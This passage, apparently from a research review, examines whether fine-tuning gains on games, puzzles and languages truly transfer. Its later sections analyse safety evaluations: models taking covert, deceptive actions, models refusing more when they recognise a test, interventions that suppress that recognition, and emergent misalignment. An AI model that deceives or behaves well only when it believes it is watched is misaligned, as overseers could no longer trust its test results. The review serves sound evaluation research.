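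Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, though they studied a harmful change in behaviour instead of a benchmark gain. The change was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject also gives harmful answers about others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to questions mostly unrelated to careers were harmful.

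The researchers scored every example, removed a fifth of the data and trained the model again with 12 seeds:

| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The random-removal control shows that having less data did not cause the differences. Repeating some examples to keep the number of training steps constant also made almost no difference. Removing the examples that a separate classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect, so the influence scores captured something the classifier missed.

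Even so, removing the most influential fifth left most of the behaviour in place. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as many harmful answers as training on all of it. Removing some of the examples therefore understates how much the full dataset changed the model, as overlapping datasets do in a control run.

The scores also partly measured how well an example taught the original task. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential fifth of examples, the share of bad answers within the trained subject fell from about 95% to slightly below 80%. A researcher studying a gain on an untrained benchmark would therefore need to measure the trained task too. Otherwise, an example that makes training more effective in general could be mistaken for one that is especially good at producing transfer.

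Influence scores worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from other model families also helped to choose which examples to remove, but less well. Researchers who use a small model to find the examples behind a larger model's gain would therefore have to retrain the larger model to confirm the result.

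## When does a skill transfer to an untrained domain?

Ruling out other causes makes transfer a more likely explanation for a gain, but researchers can also test for transfer itself. If training on puzzles taught a model a skill that mathematics needs, its gain in mathematics should remain when the base model gets a suitable prompt, enough tokens and a grader that accepts different answer formats. The gain should also appear on new problems that the model can't have memorised, including hard ones, and it should shrink as the test has less in common with the training. Such shrinkage is especially useful evidence because clearer formatting or longer answers would help on almost any test.

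### From games and puzzles to mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game against themselves, with rewards for winning. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice ones, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model by SFT on 25,000 winning game records from a larger model. The average scores were:

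| Starting model | Before | After SFT on game records | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three models without instruction tuning gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two already trained to answer questions gained 2.0 and 1.4. A format effect would produce this pattern. The models could have learned the format from the games, since they put their moves in the same kind of box that mathematics graders extract answers from.

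Learning the format probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher than the base model, even though only the base model had worked examples in its prompt. SFT on game records should also have taught the format, but self-play beat SFT by 4.8 points for this model.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, and the model's performance collapsed. They take this as evidence that the gains did not come from uninformative rewards, but a game against a random opponent still rewards better moves. A closer equivalent of random-reward training would keep the self-play but decide the winner by coin flip.

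The evidence that the models carried reasoning patterns from the games to mathematics is indirect. GPT-4.1 labeled the reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Working through cases is an ordinary way to do mathematics, so similar percentages don't show that the models learned it from the games.

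Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on seven kinds of logic puzzle and reported that its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. That average weights every benchmark equally, and the whole increase came from the three smallest. The model answered two more questions correctly out of 30 on AIME24, three more out of 40 on AMC23, and 13 more on Gaokao2024, a Chinese exam whose scores imply 91 questions. On the other four benchmarks, which total more than 7,000 questions, the changes ranged from −2.2 to 0.9 points. Weighting every question equally gives a gain of about 0.6 points. Training also rewarded correct formatting, but noise could explain a gain this small even if that reward had no effect. The paper calls its improvements statistically significant but gives no error estimates.

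For *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate new problems for more than 100 tasks, which largely rules out memorised answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of tasks at a time, with a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct format. Rewards jumped at the start of training, which they attribute to the model learning the format. Their published gains count only correct answers, but this doesn't remove the format effect, because a grader can't mark an answer correct if it can't parse the answer.

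Training on games raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, although the model improved little at the games. Skill transfer is a hard explanation to support here, since the model would first have had to learn the skill. But the same training raised the score on graph problems by only 2.7 points and lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual patterns written as text, by 2.2 points. If the algebra gain came from better answer formatting, the formatting should have helped on these problems too, unless they were too hard for it to matter.

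The researchers also trained two models on the library's mathematics tasks and tested them on standard benchmarks. On GSM8K, where the prompt included eight worked examples, both gained 0.5 points, which is well within the noise. On MATH, where the prompt had no examples, the Llama model gained 1.1 points and the Qwen model gained 9.7. The only large gain came on the benchmark without worked examples, where a format effect is most likely.

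### From puzzles to olympiad problems

Maniparambil and colleagues designed their study to separate the effects of transfer from those of practice in mathematics. They took a version of Olmo 3 7B that had already been through general SFT and trained it in two further stages on only four kinds of grid puzzle.

In the first stage, the model imitated correct puzzle solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, a much stronger reasoning model. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts each answer as a whole instead of token by token. One run used an ordinary reward for solving or partly solving the puzzle, plus a small reward for format. A parallel run added a novelty bonus, which works as follows:

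1. For each correct answer, find the 100 tokens that had the lowest probability under the SFT model, and average their negative log-probabilities.
2. Compare this average with those of the other correct answers to the same puzzle, in standard deviations, with a limit of 2 in either direction.
3. Multiply the result by 0.1 and add it to the reward.

A correct answer can therefore gain up to 0.2 if it is unusual or lose up to 0.2 if it is conventional. Wrong answers get no bonus.

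| Model | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME25, pass@1 | AIME25, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After puzzle SFT | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

To find out what had changed in the model's reasoning, the researchers divided each answer into passages of roughly 80 to 250 tokens and trained a small model to sort them into nine types, such as computing, checking and backtracking. Other language models produced the training labels and agreed with each other 86% of the time.

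On the hard olympiad problems, SFT raised the number of passages per answer from 2.8 to 19.6. Hypotheses and backtracking, both almost absent before, rose to 2.0 and 0.4 per answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer runs of computing and checking, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The novelty bonus restored backtracking to its level after SFT, and hypotheses to about 60% of their level after SFT.

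Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps the model abandon an approach that isn't working, but the link to correct answers is weak. On the 16 problems that only the novelty model solved, a hypothesis and a backtrack appeared close together in three of its 24 correct answers and eight of its 488 wrong ones. The pattern was about eight times as common in correct answers, but most correct answers did not contain it.

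The clearest gains came from the SFT stage, in which the model learned to imitate a stronger one, DeepSeek Reasoner. On AIME25, SFT accounted for 17.6 of the 19.1 points that the novelty model gained at pass@1. The SFT questions contained no mathematics, but training on mathematics almost certainly helped shape the way DeepSeek Reasoner reasons. The novelty model may have learned this way of reasoning, including the habit of writing long answers, and applied it to mathematics it already knew.

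Other results make this plausible. Ren and colleagues got large gains in mathematics from reasoning traces about Countdown alone, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues nearly doubled the MATH-500 score of an Olmo 3 base model just by setting the first two tokens of its answers. A useful control would be to give the starting model such an opening, or make it keep writing, and test it again on the same problems.

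The gain may still reflect something lasting learned from such traces, since models distilled from a stronger model kept their lead in Wang and Heckel's alignment test. The puzzle-trained model also improved on other benchmarks. On two parts of OMEGA, a synthetic mathematics benchmark, SFT raised pass@32 from 44% to 56% and from 31% to 43%. Leakage of one exam could not explain all these gains. However, OlymMATH appeared online several months before Olmo 3 did, so it does not meet the standard of fresh problems.

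**What reinforcement learning added.** OlymMATH-Hard has only 100 problems, so each is worth one point. The paper states that the novelty model solved 29 problems the starting model had missed and failed five it had solved. That implies a net gain of 24 points, but the score rose by 20. Compared with the SFT model, the novelty model gained 24 problems and lost nine, which implies a rise of 15 points, but the reported rise is 13. These counts accompany a chart that marks problems whose solve rate changed by more than a noise threshold, so they may not follow the same rule as pass@32, which counts a problem as solved after one correct answer.

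The paper's comparison of the two reinforcement-learning runs is internally consistent. Of the 100 problems, both models solved 20, the novelty model alone solved 16, the ordinary model alone solved nine, and neither solved 55. However, another table lists no correct answers from the starting model, although that model's score of 16% requires at least 16.

The novelty bonus's 7-point advantage could easily be chance. In a paired test, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time. The gain from ordinary reinforcement learning over SFT is also uncertain. Both models solved 13 of the same problems, but the reinforcement-learning model solved 16 that the SFT model missed and missed 10 that the SFT model solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 33% of the time.

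The evidence for the total rise from 16% to 36% is much stronger. Even if the novelty model had lost all 16 problems that the starting model solved, it would have had to gain 36 others, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. For both reinforcement-learning runs, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best mathematics score, which inflates the last two rows of the table. They chose the SFT checkpoint by its puzzle score, so the SFT gain is not inflated in this way.

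The novelty model did better than the ordinary model on OlymMATH-Hard, even though it averaged 56.8% on the puzzle types used in training and the ordinary model reached 63.8% at its best. Puzzle ability therefore does not fully explain the mathematics scores. Another possible factor is that the bonus made the model's answers more varied.

### What a gain at pass@32 means

Maniparambil and colleagues use pass@32 because a gain at pass@1 can come from greater consistency. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and training raises this to 90%. Pass@1 rises by 70 points, but pass@32 barely changes because the model already had a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. A large gain at pass@32 must therefore come from problems that the model seldom or never solved before, and the researchers take it as a sign that the model can solve new problems.

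Thirty-two attempts are too few to distinguish a problem the model rarely solves from one it never solves. If the success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 3%, pass@1 rises by two points, while pass@32 rises from 28% to 62%. So on hard problems, pass@32 responds to small changes in consistency much as pass@1 does on easier ones.

The puzzle study's scores depend on very few correct answers. With 32 attempts at each of 100 problems, the ordinary model gave 91 correct answers out of 3,200 and the novelty model gave 104. The novelty model led by 7 points at pass@32 with only 13 more correct answers because its correct answers were spread over more problems. It had 24 correct answers on the 16 problems that only it solved, so it must have solved at least half of those problems only once.

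Luck has a large effect at these rates. Suppose two models each have a 1-in-32 chance of solving a problem on any attempt. Each has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so 46% of the time exactly one of them will solve it. Luck could account for many of the problems that only one model solved.

Some correct answers may also be guesses. A model that picks at random from 50 plausible whole numbers has a 48% chance of getting the right one at least once in 32 attempts, while a model that keeps giving the same wrong number has no chance. More varied answers can therefore raise pass@32 without better reasoning, and the novelty bonus directly rewards variety. In small pilot runs, a general bonus for randomness reached 28% on OlymMATH-Hard, the same as the novelty bonus, although its training was less stable.

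One of the paper's examples, finding the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron, is a borderline case. The ordinary model calculated a cosine of −7/18 and in 14 of 32 attempts gave the corresponding obtuse angle. By convention, the angle between two lines is the acute one. The novelty model made the same calculation, tried other coordinate systems and eventually applied the convention. This is a real correction, as the researchers point out, but it concerns how to interpret the question and needed no new mathematics.

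Sampling settings also affect the comparison. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, but fine-tuning can change how varied a model's answers are at a given temperature. Comparing each model at its own best temperature would help separate differences in answer variety from differences in ability.

Taking more samples than *k* would also reduce the effect of luck. With *n* attempts at a problem, of which *c* are correct, the standard estimate is

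pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. This is the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes a correct one. When *n* and *k* are both 32, a single correct answer counts as a fully solved problem. With 128 attempts, a single correct answer would count as only a quarter of one at pass@32.

Giving the starting model many more attempts would directly test whether training added new ability. If it solves most of the problems the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts, training made existing solutions more common. Testing four models with 32 attempts took 11 to 12 hours on eight GPUs, so 1,024 attempts for one model would take up to about 90 hours, comparable to the 70 hours each reinforcement-learning run took. Someone would still have to read the solutions, because more attempts also produce more lucky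 guesses.

### Do gains follow what the tasks share?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 questions from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The domains were mathematics (MATH-500), science (GPQA), logic (questions about characters who always lie or always tell the truth) and puzzles (from a collection of 36 types).

| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
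|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6% → 66.3% | 10.7% → 19.6% | 21.3% → 30.3% | 2.1% → 5.9% |
| Science | 41.8% → 62.6% | 9.6% → 36.9% | 22.3% → 25.9% | 1.5% → 3.9% |
| Logic | 36.4% → 60.6% | 8.1% → 21.5% | 21.1% → 97.7% | 2.8% → 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 40.2% → 58.4% | 10.7% → 29.2% | 20.1% → 32.9% | 2.3% → 29.0% |

Performance in mathematics improved after all four kinds of training, while performance in logic and puzzles improved substantially only after training on the same domain. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered a lot of mathematics, which any further training could draw out, but little logic or puzzle-solving.

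The mathematics scores fit poorly with the idea that a specific skill transferred. Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics itself. Most of the gain probably came from something common to all the training, such as practice in finishing an answer and putting it where the grader checks for it.

The starting scores support this interpretation. Liu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 73.4% on MATH-500, higher than any post-training score in this table. On GPQA, the model started at about 10%, although guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of its answers were probably unreadable. Liu and colleagues measured it at 30.6% with worked examples in the prompt, above every score here except the one after science training. In the study's own later comparison, the mathematics-trained model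 scored 82.8% on MATH-500 instead of 66.3%. Unless the researchers changed the training, this 16.5-point difference comes from evaluation, and it is nearly as large as the gains from other domains.

The same caution applies to the study's finding that training order matters. Training on science and then mathematics lowered the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, while the reverse order gave 40.8%. Yang and colleagues describe the drop as interference with scientific reasoning. But 25.4% is about what guessing would give, so the model may instead have stopped answering multiple-choice questions in the expected form. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together avoided the drop, scoring 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic, compared with 38.3% and 88.1% for models trained on science alone and logic alone.

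Huan and colleagues looked at transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to other abilities. They tested more than 20 released reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved to match elsewhere. To compare the models, they defined a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in other domains)/(average relative gain in mathematics)

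A relative gain is the change in score divided by the starting score, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate the average. In the study's controlled experiment, a model trained by SFT on short mathematics solutions had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The high index comes from a 548% relative gain on ACPBench, the planning benchmark that also accounted for nearly all of the other SFT model's average gain. Without ACPBench, the index would be about −25.

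The reinforcement-learning model is better evidence of transfer. After training on mathematics alone, it gained 15.1 points on GPQA, 10.9 on coding and 2.6 on medical questions. Its scores also rose on all four tests of conversation, instruction-following and similar skills. The coding gain can't come from practice with option letters, although the model may have become better at finishing its programs or presenting them correctly. The medical gain was the smallest of the three reasoning gains, and medicine depends heavily on knowledge that mathematics training doesn't supply.

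*GlyphBench* compares how well training in different domains transfers to Reasoning Gym, a test outside all of them. Qwen3.5-4B scored 63.5% after training on 100 text-based games, higher than the base model and versions trained on mathematics or code. The paper concludes that reasoning gains from games can transfer better than gains from mathematics or code.

However, the test favours training on games. Reasoning Gym includes games, puzzles and planning, and some of its tasks represent visual patterns as text, much like the symbol grids used for boards in the training games. The result therefore fits the prediction that gains are larger when the training and test tasks have more in common. It doesn't show that games would also be better training for olympiad problems or software tasks.

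Unlike the studies above, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) deliberately matched tests that should benefit with tests that shouldn't, in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on three related languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). All six tests used translations of the same questions, none of which had appeared in the training data in any language.

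If the models had learned something about the structure of Semitic languages, the related languages should have gained more. Only two models improved much, and their average scores were:

| Model | Related languages | Unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.3% → 70.0% | 56.3% → 87.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.7% → 71.3% | 76.3% → 89.7% |

The larger model gained about as much on the unrelated languages as on the related ones. The smaller model gained more points on the related languages, but those also had much more room to improve. As a share of the points still available, the larger model gained 54% on related languages and 72% on unrelated ones, and the smaller model gained 52% and 56%. In a regression across all the models, related languages gained 8.2 points less than unrelated ones with the same starting score, with a standard error of 3.5. The regression treats the 42 model-language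 pairs as independent, which they are not, and each language had only 100 questions. But a large advantage for related languages would probably still have been visible.

The researchers took whichever of the four option numbers had the highest probability as the model's answer, so unreadable answers can't explain these gains. The training probably taught the two models to choose an option without first writing out their reasoning. In a separate test, Haj Ahmed and colleagues let the models reason before answering, and the ones that had gained most from fine-tuning improved by similar amounts. If the researchers had tested only Hebrew, its similarity to Arabic would have seemed a good explanation for the larger model's 44-point gain.

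## Do the same errors affect tests of safety and honesty?

Developers also fine-tune models to be safer and more honest, then evaluate them on tests that the training did not target. A better score may mean that the model would also be safer or more honest in ordinary use. But the score could also rise because the model refuses more requests of every kind, including harmful ones, or because it recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

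### Refusal as signal detection

If refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, d' (sensitivity) measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower criterion means the model refuses more readily. A benchmark of only unsafe requests measures just the hit rate, which rises with either higher sensitivity or a lower criterion.

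Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both in 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Some prompts only named a priority, such as safety. Others gave explicit conditions for applying it, and the most detailed also said what to do in doubtful cases. The average d' and criterion below come from the study, and the refusal rates are those of a model with exactly these values:

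| System prompt | d' | Criterion | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

The change in the criterion accounts for more than four of the five extra points on unsafe requests, and the change in d' was not statistically significant. All 13 models also refused more readily when the prompt told them to prioritise refusing than when it told them to prioritise answering. Differences in d' between prompts on different subjects were smaller and less consistent.

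The study changed prompts, not weights, so it does not show what safety training does. The models differed greatly in d', which means something in their training can affect it. The labels are also imperfect. A human rater agreed with the automated label on 72 of 105 responses, and the analysis counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals. A model that learned to ask about doubtful requests instead of refusing them would therefore appear less cautious.

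The same measurement works for fine-tuning. A researcher can give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same safe and unsafe requests, under the same system prompt, and report how often each model refuses each type. The safe requests have to look sensitive, because almost any model will answer an obviously harmless one, such as a request for a soup recipe.

### A change of criterion that carries over

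Fine-tuning can move a model's criterion on tests it did not target, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* shows for decisions to act. The training questions describe a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is wise. The researchers steered each of four models towards "yes", then trained an unsteered copy of each to reproduce the steered model's answers to 940 questions.

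The copies became more willing to act, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Their accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by one to five points because all four models had started out too cautious.

The shift carried over to six benchmarks the models weren't trained on, which covered calling software tools, asking for missing information and judging plans. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored, with every training seed. Sensitivity, measured by AUC on the five benchmarks that allowed it, stayed within 0.02 of its value before training. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had started too cautious. Where a model had started too ready to act, balanced accuracy mostly fell by up to four points or stayed within the error, but one model lost about ten points. A researcher who tested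 only benchmarks where the models started too cautious could have reported that their judgment had improved.

Part of the shift was a preference for the word "yes". To check whether this explained the whole shift, the researchers trained other copies to imitate a model with an artificial preference for "yes". On the two benchmarks without yes/no answers, the original copies still shifted more than these did. But for one of the two models tested, the "yes" preference alone produced half to three-quarters of the original copies' shift on those benchmarks.

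Training on correct answers greatly improved sensitivity on the physical questions and raised accuracy on them by 17 to 24 points. It brought no consistent improvement on the six other benchmarks, where the changes were no larger than those from training on shuffled answers. In this experiment, the readiness to act transferred to other benchmarks without the ability to judge when to act.

### Training against covert behaviour

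A model that refuses harmful requests and accepts safe ones in a test may still behave differently in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a large safety gain that this difference could partly explain. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

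The models had not been trained on the tests, which different researchers had built independently of the training tasks and with different methods. The tests comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in each.

But the models also recognised more often that they were being tested. To test whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added it, so recognition was a cause of good behaviour in these tests. OpenAI concluded that the rise in recognition could explain some of the improvement, and that this part might not carry over to ordinary use.

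Such an intervention can limit how much of a fall in covert action can be attributed to test recognition. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model acts covertly in 15% of runs when it does not recognise the test and in 5% when it does. If recognition rises from 20% to 60% of runs, the overall rate of covert action falls from 13% to 9% with no change in the model's dispositions. Even if the model recognised every test, the rate would fall only to 5%, so a measured rate of 0.4% would need a further cause. This calculation assumes that adding or removing a few sentences has the same effect as real recognition or its absence.

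The training reduced deception by less in a more realistic test, from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Models may have been less likely to recognise these conversations as tests, but OpenAI measured deception differently in them, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. Models also recognised tests more often after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. Training on mathematics could therefore improve a model's score on a safety test without changing how it behaves when it does not recognise a test.

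### How much does recognition add?

Later work has tried to measure the effect in open models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a post from June 2026, summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of their answers to safety benchmarks. The models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the rest. If recognising a test affects refusals only when the model mentions the test, recognition raised the overall refusal rate by at most about one percentage point (6% of 18). Models mention tests far more often on some benchmarks, where the effect could be larger.

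The comparison can also mislead, because requests that look like tests tend to be ones that models refuse anyway. The post therefore compared answers to the same question that did and did not mention testing. The gap in refusals varied considerably between checkpoints and generally grew during RLVR.

Mentions of testing also grew during RLVR, by about half on average across five benchmarks. They had first become common during SFT, probably because the training answers contained them (21% did in a sample of safety prompts). Mentions became rarer after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The post attributes this drop to the preferred answers, which mentioned a test less often than the SFT answers did (8%). A commenter objected that the rejected answers mentioned one even less often (1.6%), so DPO should have made mentions more common.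 The cause of the drop remains unclear. The drop may also depend on the benchmark, since *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates after SFT and DPO on two other benchmarks, although it too found a substantial rise after RLVR.

The kind of test a model's reasoning describes can also affect how often it refuses. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused in 35% of answers that did not mention a test, 43% of those that described a test of its abilities, and 80% of those that described a test of its safety. They then inserted sentences of each kind into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. In their main comparison, the refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher after a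 sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. A rise in test recognition after fine-tuning could therefore have a large or small effect on a safety score, depending on which kind of recognition increased.

### Suppressing recognition

A more ambitious approach is to suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested, then repeat the safety test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic used steering to suppress internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. With some of these suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

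This result is what we would expect if recognition had been improving the model's behaviour. It would also occur if the same features supported good behaviour directly. Feng and colleagues tested for that overlap in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

1. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning.
2. They fixed those neurons at their average activity in the other sentences while the model answered harmful requests.
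3. They repeated this while preserving the neurons' contribution to an internal direction associated with refusal.

Holding 5,000 neurons fixed nearly eliminated mentions of testing, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Holding the 5,000 neurons fixed also reduced refusals, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of those mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. Preserving the refusal direction restored about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of testing stayed rare.

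About half of the fall therefore came from damage to refusal itself. The rest could reflect test recognition that the model does not write down, or other functions of the same neurons. Attributing the whole fall to recognition would greatly overstate how much the model's safety depended on being tested.

Suppressing a model's mentions of being tested is not enough either, because the model can still behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The difference in behaviour between the two settings was still 7.0 points in their main model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to show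 this difference, the figures do not show how common it is elsewhere.

Researchers can also compare safety gains on benchmarks that models easily recognise as tests with gains on benchmarks that are harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models recognise a given benchmark. If a safety gain appears mainly on the easily recognised benchmarks, recognition becomes a more likely explanation, although those benchmarks may differ in other ways too.

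### When fine-tuning seems to make a model worse

The same measurement errors can exaggerate harm. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Most later studies have reused that study's scoring method, in which a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

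Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue that this method combines three kinds of behaviour. A model trained on risky financial advice may:

- give risky advice when someone asks about money, which is what it learned to do;
- bring up risky investments when an open question, such as "What is your wish?", leaves room for them;
- express hostility to humans on subjects that have nothing to do with finance.

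They count only the last as emergent misalignment and regard the second as overfitting, in which narrow training content leaks into other answers. Such leakage is plausible, since narrow fine-tuning can leave readable traces in a model's internal states even on unrelated text.

To test the scoring method, Hao and Andrews fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including medical questions, customer support and fiction. With the usual prompt, the judge flagged misalignment in several of the resulting models. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a fiction-trained model had answered a serious diving question with a rambling story, and models trained on structured output had replied in database code. One harmful answer about electrical outlets seemed to come from ignorance. They then described the training data to the judge and told it to count only misalignment,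 not these other failures. The rates fell, but traces of misalignment remained after training on finance and fiction.

The new prompt could also remove real cases. The researchers acknowledge that an answer can both contain leaked content and express a broadly harmful attitude. They checked the new prompt only by reading samples.

Jan, a commenter who had worked on the original study, replied that its judge prompt already excluded irrelevant code and that he had checked it by hand for GPT-4o. He thought leakage matters less for showing that emergent misalignment exists, because a few clear examples of the third kind are enough. He thought it matters much more for claims that one model is more misaligned than another, since leaked content might account for the whole difference. Hao and Andrews answered that they had developed their distinctions after seeing another study count financial answers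 from a finance-trained model.

To handle leakage, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) separately checks whether each answer relates to the training subject. One of the eight standard test questions is about how to make a quick buck, so a finance-trained model can easily give a bad answer even if its behavior hasn't changed more broadly. Keeping this check separate also lets researchers report how many answers they excluded.

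The misalignment rate also depends on the judge and the cut-off. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unusual data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.5% did. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused a broad change. This background rate is too low to explain the 45% that Paulo and colleagues found after training on bad career advice.

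The direction of a change may be more reliable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recalculated 75 before-and-after comparisons with five cut-offs, and the direction stayed the same in more than 96% of them. All five cut-offs were applied to the same judge's scores, so this result does not rule out errors by the judge.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) builds several of these controls into one benchmark, which measures eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, and excludes questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of 13 harmful datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment barely increased in these models, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the increases after harmful training.

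Across eight models tested on all 13 datasets, the results agreed well with the older eight-question rate on the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84), but the older rate often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour. The older rate can also understate harm as well as overstate it. Models trained on insecure code, for example, scored zero on the eight questions on average but discriminated more than before.

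Some of the measured harm may still come from lost ability. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points on ordinary capability tests, and a model that has forgotten facts will give more false answers even if it has not become more deceptive. The benchmark leaves incoherent answers out of its misalignment rates, but the share of coherent answers fell by 23 points for Ministral and 26.5 for Qwen3-8B, so the rates before and after training describe different sets of answers. The excluded answers may not resemble the rest, as with unreadable mathematics answers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training seed.
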